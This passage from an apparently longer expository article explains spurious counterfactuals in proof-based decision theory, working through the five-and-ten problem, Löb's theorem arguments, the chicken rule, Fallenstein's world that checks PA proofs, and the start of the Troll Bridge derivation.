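The nine-line derivation covers the pair (5, 0). A shorter version starts by supposing that PA proves A ≠ 10. Then PA also proves A = 10 → U = 0, so the agent finds a proof that taking the $10 bill pays 0. It also finds a proof that taking the $5 bill pays 5, since 5 is the first payoff it tries and that payoff has an ordinary proof. The agent therefore takes the $5 bill. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10.

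With (0, 0), Löb's theorem works in favour of the larger bill:

1. Suppose PA proves A ≠ 5. Then it proves A = 5 → U = 0, and the agent finds 0 for the $5 bill.
2. For the $10 bill the agent finds either 0 or 10. Neither is below 0, and ties go to 10, so the agent takes the $10 bill.
3. PA can prove steps 1 and 2, so it proves □(A ≠ 5) → A ≠ 5.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 5, and the agent takes the $10 bill.

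The agent chooses correctly here, but it has recorded a payoff of 0 for a bill that is worth 5. The earlier derivation fails at line 3 for this pair, because PA cannot rule out that the agent also finds 0 for the $5 bill, in which case it would break the tie in favor of 10.

The pair (5, 7) can be ruled out without Löb's theorem. Whether the agent finds a payoff of 7 or 10 for the $10 bill, this is more than the 5 it finds for the $5 bill, so it takes the $10 bill and receives 10. A sound theory therefore cannot prove A = 10 → U = 7, and the agent finds the true payoff of 10.

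The same reasoning establishes the rule for all starting values. If f10 is below both 5 and f5, then a proof of A ≠ 10 would leave the agent with f10 for the $10 bill and a higher value for the $5 bill, so Löb's theorem applies as it did for (5, 0). Conversely, if the agent takes the $5 bill, it must have found the true payoff of 5 for that bill, because PA is sound. It must therefore have found a value below 5 for the $10 bill, which can only be f10. If f10 were not also below f5, the argument for (0, 0) would yield a proof in PA of the false statement A ≠ 5.

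The condition does not include the true value of the better action, so an agent with f5 = 5 and f10 = 0 would take the $5 bill even if U paid a million dollars for A = 10. But a small change in the lists can reverse the choice. With f5 = 5, the agent takes the $5 bill if f10 is 4 and the $10 bill if f10 is 5.

The same rule can be applied to more than two actions by comparing them in pairs. Benson-Tilsen shows that exactly one action wins all its comparisons, and that the agent takes it. Suppose the agent can also choose a $20 bill, and it tries 5 as the first payoff for the $5 bill and 0 as the first payoff for each of the others. It then takes the $5 bill, the worst of the three. Starting values are safe whatever the true payoffs are only if they are at least as high as every possible payoff. Starting that high has the same effect as the chicken rule.

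### A hostile supplier of valid proofs

In these examples the misleading proof turns up in the agent's own search. Slepnev had already constructed a case in 2012 in which another program supplies it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for such agents, and sets out to make that intuition formal. Its agent receives a proof P from outside, checks it, and acts on it only if it is valid. With the actions renamed to match the five-and-ten problem, the programs are:

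```
U():
    if A(Q()) == 5: return 5
    return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
       "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise choose by some other method
```

The agent requires a proof that action a yields u and that every other action yields at most u. The program Q supplies this proof. Slepnev needed Q because a proof P could never be long enough to contain statements about A(P), which would have to include P itself. A statement about A(Q()) only has to include the short text of Q.

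Let X be the statement "A(Q()) = 5 → U = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 5 → U ≤ 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. X mentions Q and Q searches for X, but quining makes such a pair of definitions possible. The argument then runs:

1. If PA proves X, then Q finds a proof of X and hands it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 5.
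3. U returns 5. Both halves of X are now true, the second because its premise is false.
4. PA can prove steps 1 to 3, so it proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

None of this requires an oracle. Q is an ordinary program, and its search ends because the proof exists.

Checking the proof more carefully would not help the agent, because the proof is valid, PA is sound, and X is true. The agents with the two lists are in the same position. For the pair (5, 0), PA proves A = 10 → U = 0, which is true because the agent does not take the $10 bill. The mistake is to treat this true conditional as information about what the agent would get by taking the $10 bill.

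Slepnev concludes that a source of mathematical arguments can be unsafe for an agent to use even if it guarantees that the arguments are valid, because valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions. Q differs from a harmless search only in that it discards every proof that isn't a proof of X, including the ordinary argument for taking the $10 bill.

A programmer could also build a bad proof search by accident. Slepnev gives the example of a search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs, which is meant to save time. If the branch of U that returns 10 contains a long computation, this search may find a short spurious proof in favour of 5 before it finds the ordinary proof. If the long branch returned 0 instead, the same search might lead the agent to the correct action for a spurious reason, much as the pair (0, 0) does.

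### Agents with a default action

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that face agents who are part of the world they act on, present the five-and-ten problem with a simpler agent:

```
A():
    for a long time, search for proofs of
       "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y",
       with x and y from {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
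    otherwise: return 10
```

An agent with enough time for its search always takes the $5 bill, although one would expect it to find no proof with x > y and fall back on the $10 bill. Let P be the statement "A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it returns 5, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and a long enough search will find a proof.

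This version is shorter than Benson-Tilsen's because every proof that triggers the test leads to the same action, so it doesn't matter which proof comes first. The drawback is that the agent treats the two bills differently, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in this respect. The ordinary payoffs, x = 5 and y = 10, fail the test x > y, so the agent skips the ordinary proof just as Q does. If the agent instead returned 10 on finding a proof with y > x, and 5 otherwise, it would take the $10 bill.

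They also consider an agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first comparison it proves. It takes the $10 bill, because the ordinary proofs about this U are very short. But they argue that this success is fragile, for the reason Slepnev gave. If someone replaces U with a program that provably returns the same values but is harder to predict, the shortest proof is spurious.

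Further thought does not correct the error, and neither does the outcome. An agent that takes the $5 bill receives $5, as its proof implied, and never observes what the $10 bill would have brought. Uncertainty about its own hardware does not necessarily help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95 percent certain of being in a five-and-ten problem can still make the same error within that 95 percent. Uncertainty can also give an agent new bad reasons for its choice. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may then expect the right path to go badly, because taking it would mean the agent was insane. If that expectation is why the agent goes left, its reasoning is faulty.

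*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 workshop, traces the problem to comparisons with actions the agent does not take. It contrasts Slepnev's agents with one designed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal. If the goal is a payoff of at least 7, this agent could take the $5 bill only by proving that U is at least 7 when U is in fact 5, which is impossible in a sound theory. The agent makes no claim about the bill it leaves, so a spurious claim about that bill cannot influence it.

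Fallenstein shows that the problem affects more than idealised maximisers. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best available, but the problem also arises for an agent that takes a default action unless it can prove that another action yields more. If the default is to take the $10 bill, the agent may prove A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 1, and so take the $5 bill instead. Taking the $5 bill makes A = 10 false, which makes the second conditional true. Demski and Garrabrant's agent follows this design, and its default is the action it should have taken.

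## First view: the agent must be unable to rule out any of its actions

The misleading payoffs in the five-and-ten problem all depended on a refutation, meaning a proof in PA that the agent does not take some action. So if PA cannot refute any of the agent's actions and can prove the world's true payoffs, the agent is safe from spurious counterfactuals. One view treats this as the solution, holding that provable implication adequately describes what would happen if the agent acted differently, as long as the agent's own theory cannot rule out any action.

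Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, takes the technique from the halting problem. Suppose a Universal Predictor could correctly decide whether any given program halts. A program could then run the predictor on its own code and do the opposite of the prediction, so no such predictor can exist. The same trick works against weaker predictors that do exist, including an agent's own proof search. For an agent with a provability oracle, the trick becomes the chicken rule: if PA proves that the agent does not take action a, the agent immediately takes action a.

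Nesov came up with the rule in April 2011. Later that year, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much cleaner result there. Someone rediscovered the idea in 2023, again as a solution to spurious counterfactuals.

### The 2011 agent on Newcomb's problem

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the chicken rule first and then searches for payoffs:

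```
A():
    for each action a, in a fixed order:      # the chicken rule
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:                        # the proof search
        find some u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest u found
```

Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

Lemma 1 states that PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both conditionals follow from the text of U and the fact that the two calls to A return the same value. The proof uses nothing else about how A works, so the only property of the oracle it requires is that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

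Lemma 2 states that PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose PA also proved A = 1 → U = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would let PA prove A ≠ 1, because U cannot return both values. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take action 1, or action 2 if it checked action 2 first and PA had refuted that too. Either way, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it does not take, so PA would be unsound. The same reasoning applies to every other false payoff. If PA is sound, the agent therefore finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, and takes one box.

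The last part of this argument doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. In any world, if PA refuted one of the agent's actions, the agent would take the first refuted action it checked, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it doesn't refute any of the agent's actions. It also can't prove which action the agent takes, because a proof of A = 1 would give a proof of A ≠ 2.

The order in which the agent tries payoffs no longer matters, since PA proves at most one payoff for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, the derivation that led to the $5 bill began by supposing that PA proves A = 5. PA then also proves A ≠ 10, so an agent without the rule might find a payoff of 0 for the $10 bill and leave it. An agent with the rule that checks the $10 bill first takes it instead. The derivation now yields □(A = 5) → A = 10, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove A = 5, which would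 require □(A = 5) → A = 5.

An agent that ignored the actions PA refutes would have nothing left to choose, though ignoring them may seem less perverse than taking one. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader proposed ignoring refuted actions and choosing the best of the others. Another participant called this fatalism, because the agent would be asking what the laws of nature determine it will do instead of what it should do. Löb's theorem provides a stronger objection. If the agent ignores every refuted action, PA proves □(A ≠ a) → A ≠ a for each action a, so by Löb's theorem PA refutes every action.

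### What the agent can still prove

The rule leaves the agent with the knowledge it needs. Nesov points out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only statements like "I cooperate" have to be unprovable. Cooperation depends on conditionals such as "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", and these can stay provable.

In the discussion of the same post, Nesov suggests that this combination could explain what control is. An agent would control an event if it cannot predict the event outright but can predict it given each of its own actions. The second box in Newcomb's problem fits this description. PA cannot prove that the box is full, since that would amount to proving A = 1, but it proves that the box is full if A = 1 and empty if A = 2. By this standard, the agent controls what is in the box, even though the predictor acted earlier. It does not control the $1,000 in the other box, because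 PA proves the money is there whatever the agent does.

The rule also addresses the puzzle of how an agent can reason about an action when it follows logically that the agent does not take it. Since PA cannot disprove "A = a" for any action a, adding that statement to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory, from which the agent can draw conclusions about the action. The agent is still deterministic, but PA cannot prove which action it takes.

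A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* first presents this as a general recipe for constructing counterfactual worlds, then withdraws most of that claim. One could get similar theories by replacing A with an equivalent program that is too complicated for PA to analyse. But this requires first finding every copy of A in the world, which is a large part of what the proof search is for. The chicken rule avoids this step because the agent makes itself hard to analyse, and its copies share that property wherever they are. The rule doesn't help someone evaluate a program that lacks it, such as "return Low".

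### How strong a theory must be to predict the agent

The proof that the agent takes one box assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove. A somewhat stronger theory can predict the agent, and the strength it needs depends on the number of actions. Suppose the agent checks its actions in the order a1, a2, ..., an. Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out what a refutation of a1 or a2 would imply. For a1, PA proves each of the following:

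1. □(A ≠ a1) → A = a1, from the agent's code.
2. □□(A ≠ a1) → □(A = a1), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(A ≠ a1) → □□(A ≠ a1), by D3.
4. □(A ≠ a1) → □(A = a1), from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(A ≠ a1) → □⊥, because PA would prove both A ≠ a1 and A = a1.

So PA knows that it can refute a1 only if it is inconsistent. For a2 the conclusion is weaker, because the agent takes a2 only if the rule has not already stopped at a1:

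1. □(A ≠ a2) → (A = a2 or □(A ≠ a1)), from the agent's code.
2. □(A ≠ a2) → (A = a2 or □⊥), from line 1 and the result for a1.
3. □(A ≠ a2) → □(A = a2 or □⊥), from line 2 by D1, D2 and D3.
4. □(A ≠ a2) → □□⊥, because PA would prove both A ≠ a2 and "A = a2 or □⊥", and therefore □⊥.

Each further action adds one box in the same way. If PA proves A ≠ ai, the agent takes ai unless the rule stopped earlier, and stopping earlier implies □ⁱ⁻¹⊥. PA therefore also proves "A = ai or □ⁱ⁻¹⊥", and the two proofs together give □ⁱ⊥.

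The converse implications also hold. If PA proves ⊥, it refutes a1, because it proves everything. If PA proves □⊥, it proves that the oracle reports a refutation of a1, so it proves A = a1 and hence A ≠ a2. Repeating this argument, we find that PA refutes ai exactly when □ⁱ⊥ holds, and the rule fires for some action exactly when □ⁿ⊥ holds.

PA+n has the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so it proves that the rule never fires. PA+(n−1) cannot prove this, because ¬□ⁿ⊥ is equivalent to the consistency of PA+(n−1). In a world where PA proves the true payoff of every action, PA+n can also prove that the agent finds these payoffs and no others, and therefore which action the agent takes.

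Newcomb's problem has two actions, so there are three cases. The table shows what the agent would return in each:

| Case | Agent checks one-boxing first | Agent checks two-boxing first |
|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | one box | both boxes |
| PA is consistent, but PA+1 is inconsistent | both boxes | one box |
| PA+1 is consistent | one box | one box |

Only the last row describes the actual natural numbers, but PA cannot rule out the other two. PA+2 rules out both and proves that the agent takes one box, whatever order it checks the actions in. PA+1 rules out only the top row, which is enough to prove this if the agent checks two-boxing first. The agent takes both boxes only when the rule fires, and critics of this view base their main objection on those cases.

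PA+2 proves that the agent that consults PA takes one box. One reader objected that no sound theory could prove this, because a theory that proves A = 1 also proves A ≠ 2, and an agent that consulted that theory would respond by taking both boxes. But an agent that consults PA+2 is a different program from the one that consults PA, and PA+2 does not prove that this second agent takes one box. Only a still stronger theory, such as PA+4, can prove what it does.

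The equivalences also show that the agent needs less than the soundness of PA. The rule never fires as long as □ⁿ⊥ is false, that is, as long as PA+(n−1) is consistent. Once the agent has two actions, the consistency of its own theory is not enough, and PA with the false axiom □⊥ is again the counterexample. This theory proves that the rule stops at a1, so it refutes a2. But it does not actually refute a1, so the agent takes a2, however low its utility.

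### The agent as a formula of arithmetic

One can define the same kind of agent without any program or oracle. The diagonal lemma supplies the self-reference. With two actions, C and D, the formula specifies the agent's choice as follows:

1. Apply the chicken rule to each action in turn.
2. If there are numbers u > v such that PA proves "A = C → U = u, and A = D → U = v", choose C.
3. Otherwise choose D.

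Unlike the 2011 agent, this one never gives up, because D is its default. Demski and Garrabrant's agent favoured one of its actions, but this one chooses the action with the higher payoff if PA proves both true payoffs and PA+1 is consistent. Suppose D has the higher payoff. For the agent to choose C at line 2, PA would have to prove a false payoff for at least one action. PA would then also prove that the agent does not take that action, which the consistency of PA+1 rules out. The agent therefore reaches line 3 and chooses D. If C has the higher payoff, the agent chooses C at line 2.

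The formula also cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The world now returns one payoff for each player, and the formula takes the player's number as an input, so its two outputs, A1 and A2, are not the same by definition. Löb's theorem shows that they are equal anyway:

1. Both players check their actions in the same order. By the equivalences above, either the rule fires for both and they choose the same action, or it fires for neither.
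2. Suppose PA proves A1 = A2. Then PA also proves, for each player, that C leads to 2 and D leads to 1. If the rule fires for neither player, both choose C.
3. PA can prove lines 1 and 2, so it proves □(A1 = A2) → A1 = A2.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A1 = A2. If PA+1 is consistent, the rule does not fire and both players cooperate.

Line 1 would fail for players who check their actions in different orders.

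### Agents whose choice PA can prove

Some agents choose well even though PA can prove what they do. Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* gives an example in which someone offers the agent chocolate. Let A mean that the agent says yes, and U that it gets the chocolate. The offer is U ↔ A. The agent says yes exactly when PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, so A ↔ □(A → U). PA proves A → U from the offer. By D1 it also proves □(A → U), and therefore A.

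PA therefore proves that the agent says yes and that it doesn't say no. It also proves every conditional about what would happen if the agent said no, including that saying no would lead to chocolate. But the agent never uses these conditionals, because the first proof it looked for exists.

Slepnev then changes the offer so that the agent gets the chocolate only by saying no. Now U ↔ ¬A, so A → U is equivalent to ¬A, and the agent's definition becomes A ↔ □¬A. This is the chicken rule for a single action, and A is equivalent to □⊥, as in the derivation for a1. If PA is consistent, the agent says no and gets the chocolate, but PA cannot prove that it does.

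This is a small version of the best-outcome-first agent, with two outcomes, and it tries yes before no. PA can prove what such an agent does if an ordinary proof shows that the first action it tries leads to the best outcome on its list. In the five-and-ten problem with the outcomes 10 and 5, an agent that tries the $10 bill first needs only the proof of A = 10 → U = 10, so PA proves that it takes the $10 bill. An agent that tries the $5 bill first starts by checking whether PA proves A = 5 → U = 10, which is equivalent to PA refuting A = 5 because the $5 bill never pays 10. This agent also takes the $10 bill, but proving that requires assuming that PA is consistent.

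In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the best outcome on the list is getting the contents of two full boxes, which neither action can achieve. PA can prove that an action leads to this outcome only by refuting the action. So the agent's first two queries are whether PA refutes one-boxing and whether it refutes two-boxing, and it takes either action if PA refutes it. These queries are exactly the chicken rule, though the design doesn't include it as an explicit rule, and the agent behaves as in the middle column of the table above. Slepnev remarks that it is easy to prove that the agent takes one box, but this proof needs assumptions beyond PA.

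A refutation does no harm to an agent that starts its search with the best outcome. If PA refutes any action, the search stops in its first pass, at an action that provably leads to that outcome. So if PA is sound, either it refutes no action, as with the explicit rule, or the agent gets the best outcome on its list.

The view's requirement is therefore slightly too strong. PA may refute an action as long as the refutation cannot make that action look worse than the one the agent takes instead. A descending search guarantees this if there is a best outcome to start from. The explicit rule also works when payoffs have no upper limit.

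### Whether any other design would do

Benson-Tilsen argues that only the chicken rule guarantees the best choice, at least for agents that stop at the first payoff they can prove for each action. This follows from the theorem about search orders, under the same assumptions about U and PA. The programmer knows which actions and payoffs are possible, but not which payoff belongs to which action. To guarantee the best choice, the agent must therefore start every search at the highest possible payoff or, if no payoff is highest, at a formal value above all of them. Starting there amounts to following the chicken rule.

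To see why, let i be the action whose search starts lowest, at f, and suppose some payoff y is higher than f. (If several actions start at f, let i be the one that loses ties.) Another action k may yield y. Then f loses the comparison with both k's true payoff and the first payoff on k's list, so by the theorem the agent never takes i, even if i yields a million times as much as y.

The last step assumes that payoffs above y are possible. Without this assumption, the corollary has a small exception. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 5 and 10, and ties go to the second of two actions. An agent that starts at 10 for the first action and 5 for the second then always chooses correctly, although 5 is not the highest payoff.

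A stronger theorem applies to agents of almost any design. It assumes that the agent learns about the world only by asking the oracle whether PA proves conditionals of the form "A = a → U = u". The agent must also return some action for every possible pattern of answers, including patterns that never occur. In a simple world, a table assigns each action a payoff, which can be arbitrarily large. An agent that meets these conditions and makes the best choice in every simple world must follow the chicken rule.

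The proof for two actions is short. In a simple world, PA proves only the true payoff of an action it does not rule out, and every payoff of an action it does rule out.

1. Let a be the action the agent takes if PA refutes both actions, and let b be the other action.
2. Suppose the agent also takes a if PA refutes only b.
3. Then the agent takes a whenever PA refutes b. PA can prove this, so it proves □(A ≠ b) → A ≠ b, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ b.
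4. The agent therefore takes a. Neither pattern of answers contains any information about what b really pays, so the agent would still take a if b paid far more. It does not make the best choice in every simple world.

An agent that meets this condition must therefore take b if PA refutes only b, as the chicken rule requires. If PA refutes both actions, the agent takes a, which also follows the rule. PA cannot refute only a. It proves that the agent takes a if PA is inconsistent, so if it also refuted a, it would prove its own consistency.

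With more actions, the agent has to apply the rule to each in turn. The order may vary, but it can depend only on the payoffs of actions the agent has already checked.

The theorem does not cover Slepnev's 2010 agent, whose limited search can miss proofs that an oracle would report. It also excludes worlds with other oracle-using players, because PA may be unable to prove what those players do, and therefore unable to prove a payoff for some actions. Requiring the agent to answer every pattern, even an impossible one, may exclude some designs that would do well in practice.

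### The complaint about self-sabotage

Even so, Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen offers the corollary as small evidence that this may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

A defender of the rule can reply that the agent gives up very little, because it keeps every conditional about its actions and lacks only a proof, in one particular theory, of what it will do. Anyone who assumes that PA+1 is consistent can predict a two-action agent in a simple world. The agent doesn't need this prediction to choose, and the five-and-ten problem shows how such a prediction can mislead it.

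Benson-Tilsen leaves open the harder question of whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. Removing the rule can change the agent's choice, even though the rule never fires and so looks like dead code, because the rule affects what PA can prove about the program. For example, the agent from the five-and-ten problem that tries a payoff of 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill takes the $10 bill with the rule and the $5 bill without it, so it gains $5 by keeping the rule.

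An agent that reasons in PA may be unable to recognize this advantage. PA proves that the version without the rule takes the $5 bill, but it does not prove that the version with the rule takes the $10 bill. An agent that reasons in PA+2 about a successor that consults PA can prove both facts, so it has a reason to keep the rule. If the successor also has to consult PA+2, the same difficulty arises with PA+2.

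Another complaint concerns agents that have evidence about themselves. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. When it pictures 5, anyone with scans of its brain can show that it will choose 5. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* described a similar case, in which the agent watches an exact copy of itself act in the same situation.

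Neither case is a problem if only other people have the evidence, because the rule prevents only the agent's own theory from predicting its action. But if the agent sees the scan and adds "I will choose 5" to its axioms, its theory proves that it will not choose 10, so the rule requires it to choose 10. Either the new axiom is false or the agent does not follow the rule. The proof that the rule never fires assumes that the agent's theory is sound, and nobody can guarantee this once the theory includes evidence from brain scans.

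The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that assign probabilities to statements instead of looking for proofs. Such an agent evaluates an action by calculating the expected payoff on the supposition that it takes the action. As Benson-Tilsen explains, this calculation fails if the agent gives the action a probability of 0. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. But in a framework by Paul Christiano and others for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a value above 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

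## Second view: what arithmetic implies is not what would happen

Critics of the first view grant that the chicken rule keeps PA from proving that the agent won't take a given action. They object that a conditional that PA proves can still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. If they are right, spurious counterfactuals are only one kind of error that comes from relying on provable implication, and the chicken rule doesn't remove the others.

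Alex Flint's retelling of the five-and-ten problem shows the difference between the two kinds of "if". An autonomous car can take a fast route and arrive at 1pm, or a slow route and arrive at 2pm. It lists sentences that give an arrival time for each route, shuffles the list, and searches for a proof of each sentence in turn. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier time in that sentence. By chance, the first sentence gives 2pm for the slow route and 3pm for the fast one. This sentence is provable for the same reason as in the five-and-ten problem, so with a long enough search the car takes the slow route. A reader objected that nothing can contain a perfect model of itself. Flint replied that a perfect self-model would not have helped, because the car's mistake was how it used the model. Although the car's sentence is true, "3pm" is the wrong answer for a passenger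 who asks when the fast route would get them there, because the passenger is asking about the roads.

The chicken rule would have corrected this car, so the example does not count against the rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* tries to show that misleading proofs can get past the rule, and calls it a "hack" that avoids one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals. Suppose PA proves, from facts about a perfect predictor, that the predictor expects the agent to take $5. PA also proves that if the agent takes $10, the predictor expects $10. The predictor cannot expect both, so PA can prove that taking $10 leads to any payoff at all, apparently without proving anything about the choice itself. But the same two premises prove that the agent does not take $10. An agent with a provability oracle would learn that such a proof exists, and the rule would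 apply. A successful counterexample has to mislead the agent about an action that PA does not rule out. Benja Fallenstein found one by examining how the rule keeps PA from ruling out the agent's actions.

### The models in which the agent acts differently

By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves A = a → U = u exactly when U = u holds in every model of PA in which A = a holds. A proof-based agent therefore judges each action by the models in which it takes that action. Fallenstein calls these models "impossible possible worlds", because the agent takes only one action in the ordinary numbers. If PA proves that the agent does not take action a, then no model of PA has the agent taking it, and PA proves A = a → U = u for every payoff u. The chicken rule guarantees that the agent takes each action in at least one model.

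In Newcomb's problem, the 2011 agent takes both boxes only in models where the chicken rule fires. Such a model contains a nonstandard "proof" that the agent does not take both boxes, and the agent takes both because of it. Everything the agent concludes about taking both boxes therefore comes from models in which the rule has fired.

This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. Two-boxing pays $1,000 in every model, whatever led the agent to do it. Benson-Tilsen's theorems assume worlds of this kind. But a world program can also check what PA proves about the agent, and then a model in which the rule has been triggered may not show what would happen if the agent took the action.

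In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein turns the reading by models into a definition that an outsider can apply to any agent. Action a leads to outcome o if PA proves A = a → U = o and does not prove A ≠ a. The definition gives no answer in two cases. If PA refutes the action, the agent takes it in no model of PA. If the outcome differs between the models in which the agent takes the action, the counterfactual is ambiguous. For the program "return Low", the best-outcome-first procedure recommended Med. Fallenstein's definition assigns no outcome to Med or High, which is better than assigning a wrong one.

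When the definition assigns an outcome to every action, the best-outcome-first agent takes the best action by that standard. Any proof it finds concerns an action that PA does not refute, so the proof identifies the outcome to which the action leads, and the agent tries the best outcomes first. Fallenstein describes this result as rather trivial, but it suggests that the definition can at least show when to expect good choices. Suppose a world rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. An agent that reasons in PA may choose badly here, but the definition gives no outcome for action 1, which wins in some models and loses in others, and this gap is a reason not to expect too much of the agent.

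### A world that checks what PA proves

Fallenstein's counterexample has two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. With payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, the world program is:

```
U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 1": return 0
    return 10
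```

PA is sound, so if it proves that an agent does not take action 1, the agent doesn't take it. The line that returns 0 therefore never runs, and any agent that takes action 1, such as the one-line program "return 1", gets 10. The best-outcome-first agent takes action 2, even though action 1 looks clearly better.

Let X be the statement "A = 1 → U = 0". The agent tries the payoffs in the order 10, 5, 0, and for each payoff it tries action 1 before action 2.

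1. PA proves A = 2 → U = 5 from the text of U. The search therefore stops at this query, if it has not stopped before.
2. So the agent returns 1 only if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10 or A = 1 → U = 5, because these are the only earlier queries that lead to action 1.
3. Suppose that PA proves X, and that A = 1. By step 2, PA also proves that action 1 pays 10 or 5. The payoff cannot have two values, so PA proves A ≠ 1.
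4. U then returns 0, since the agent takes action 1 and PA refutes it. So if PA proves X, X is true.
5. PA can prove steps 1 to 4, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

If the agent took action 1, it would receive 0, by X. U returns 0 only if PA proves A ≠ 1, so PA would have proved A ≠ 1 when it was false. Since PA is sound, the agent does not take action 1. It takes action 2 and receives 5.

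X is not a spurious counterfactual, because PA does not refute action 1. If it did, it would also prove A = 1 → U = 10. The agent looks for a proof of this first, so it would take action 1, and PA would again have proved something false. X therefore meets the requirement of the first view. Adding an explicit chicken rule does not help either, since the agent would then take action 1 only if PA refutes it or proves that it yields at least 5, and the argument for X still works.

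By X, if A = 1, then PA proves A ≠ 1. Conversely, if PA proves A ≠ 1, then the agent's first query succeeds and the agent takes action 1. So PA proves A = 1 ↔ □(A ≠ 1), which makes A = 1 equivalent to □⊥, as in the example of the refused chocolate. The agent therefore takes action 1 only in models where PA is "inconsistent" and the oracle answers "yes" to every query. In those models the agent stops at its first query, while U finds a "proof" of A ≠ 1 and returns 0.

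Fallenstein's definition gives an answer for both actions, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so by this standard the agent has made the best choice. The counterexample is more troubling than the ambiguous case because nothing in the definition indicates a problem.

### The same world and a stronger theory

The derivation depends on the theory in which the agent searches. Let B be a best-outcome-first agent that looks for proofs in PA+1, and put B in place of A in the same world, which still checks for proofs in PA. B takes action 1:

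1. Suppose PA proves B ≠ 1. Then PA also proves B = 1 → U = 10, and so does PA+1. This is B's first query, so B returns 1.
2. PA can verify that a search has succeeded, so PA also proves B = 1. PA is then inconsistent.
3. PA can prove steps 1 and 2, so it proves □(B ≠ 1) → □⊥.
4. PA+1 has the axiom ¬□⊥. It therefore proves ¬□(B ≠ 1), and so B = 1 → U = 10.
5. B's first query succeeds. B takes action 1 and receives 10.

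Steps 1 to 3 also hold for the original agent, but PA lacks the axiom needed for step 4.

The stronger theory helps an agent that reasons in it, but it doesn't give an outsider the expected answer about what the original agent's action 1 leads to. Since A = 1 is equivalent to □⊥, PA+1 proves A ≠ 1. If the outsider applies Fallenstein's definition with PA+1 in place of PA, there are no models in which the original agent takes action 1, so the definition gives no answer.

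B's success also depends on its theory being stronger than the one the world checks. Suppose U instead returns 0 for action 1 if PA+1 proves B ≠ 1. The derivability conditions and Löb's theorem also hold for PA+1, so the derivation of X works with PA+1 in place of PA, and B takes action 2. An agent that searches in PA+2 gets 10 in this new world, but a world that checks for proofs in PA+2 defeats it. Each of these worlds can be handled by some theory in the sequence, but no single theory in the sequence can handle all of them.

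### Troll Bridge

The best-known example of this kind comes from Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also reach the other side through a stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being on the bridge when it explodes. In the version for proof-based agents, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion −10 and the stream 0:

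```
U():
    if A() == stream: return 0
    if PA proves ⊥: return -10        # the troll blows up the bridge
    return 10

A():
    for each payoff u in (10, 0):
        for each action a in (cross, stream):
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u": return a
    return stream
```

PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe for anyone who crosses. But PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. Let Y be the statement "A = cross → U = −10".

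1. Suppose that PA proves Y, and that the agent crosses. From the agent's code, PA must have proved A = cross → U = 10 or A = cross → U = 0.
2. Either of these conflicts with Y, so PA proves A ≠ cross.
3. From A ≠ cross, PA proves A = cross → U = 10. This is the agent's first query, and PA can verify that it succeeds. So PA also proves A = cross, and is inconsistent.
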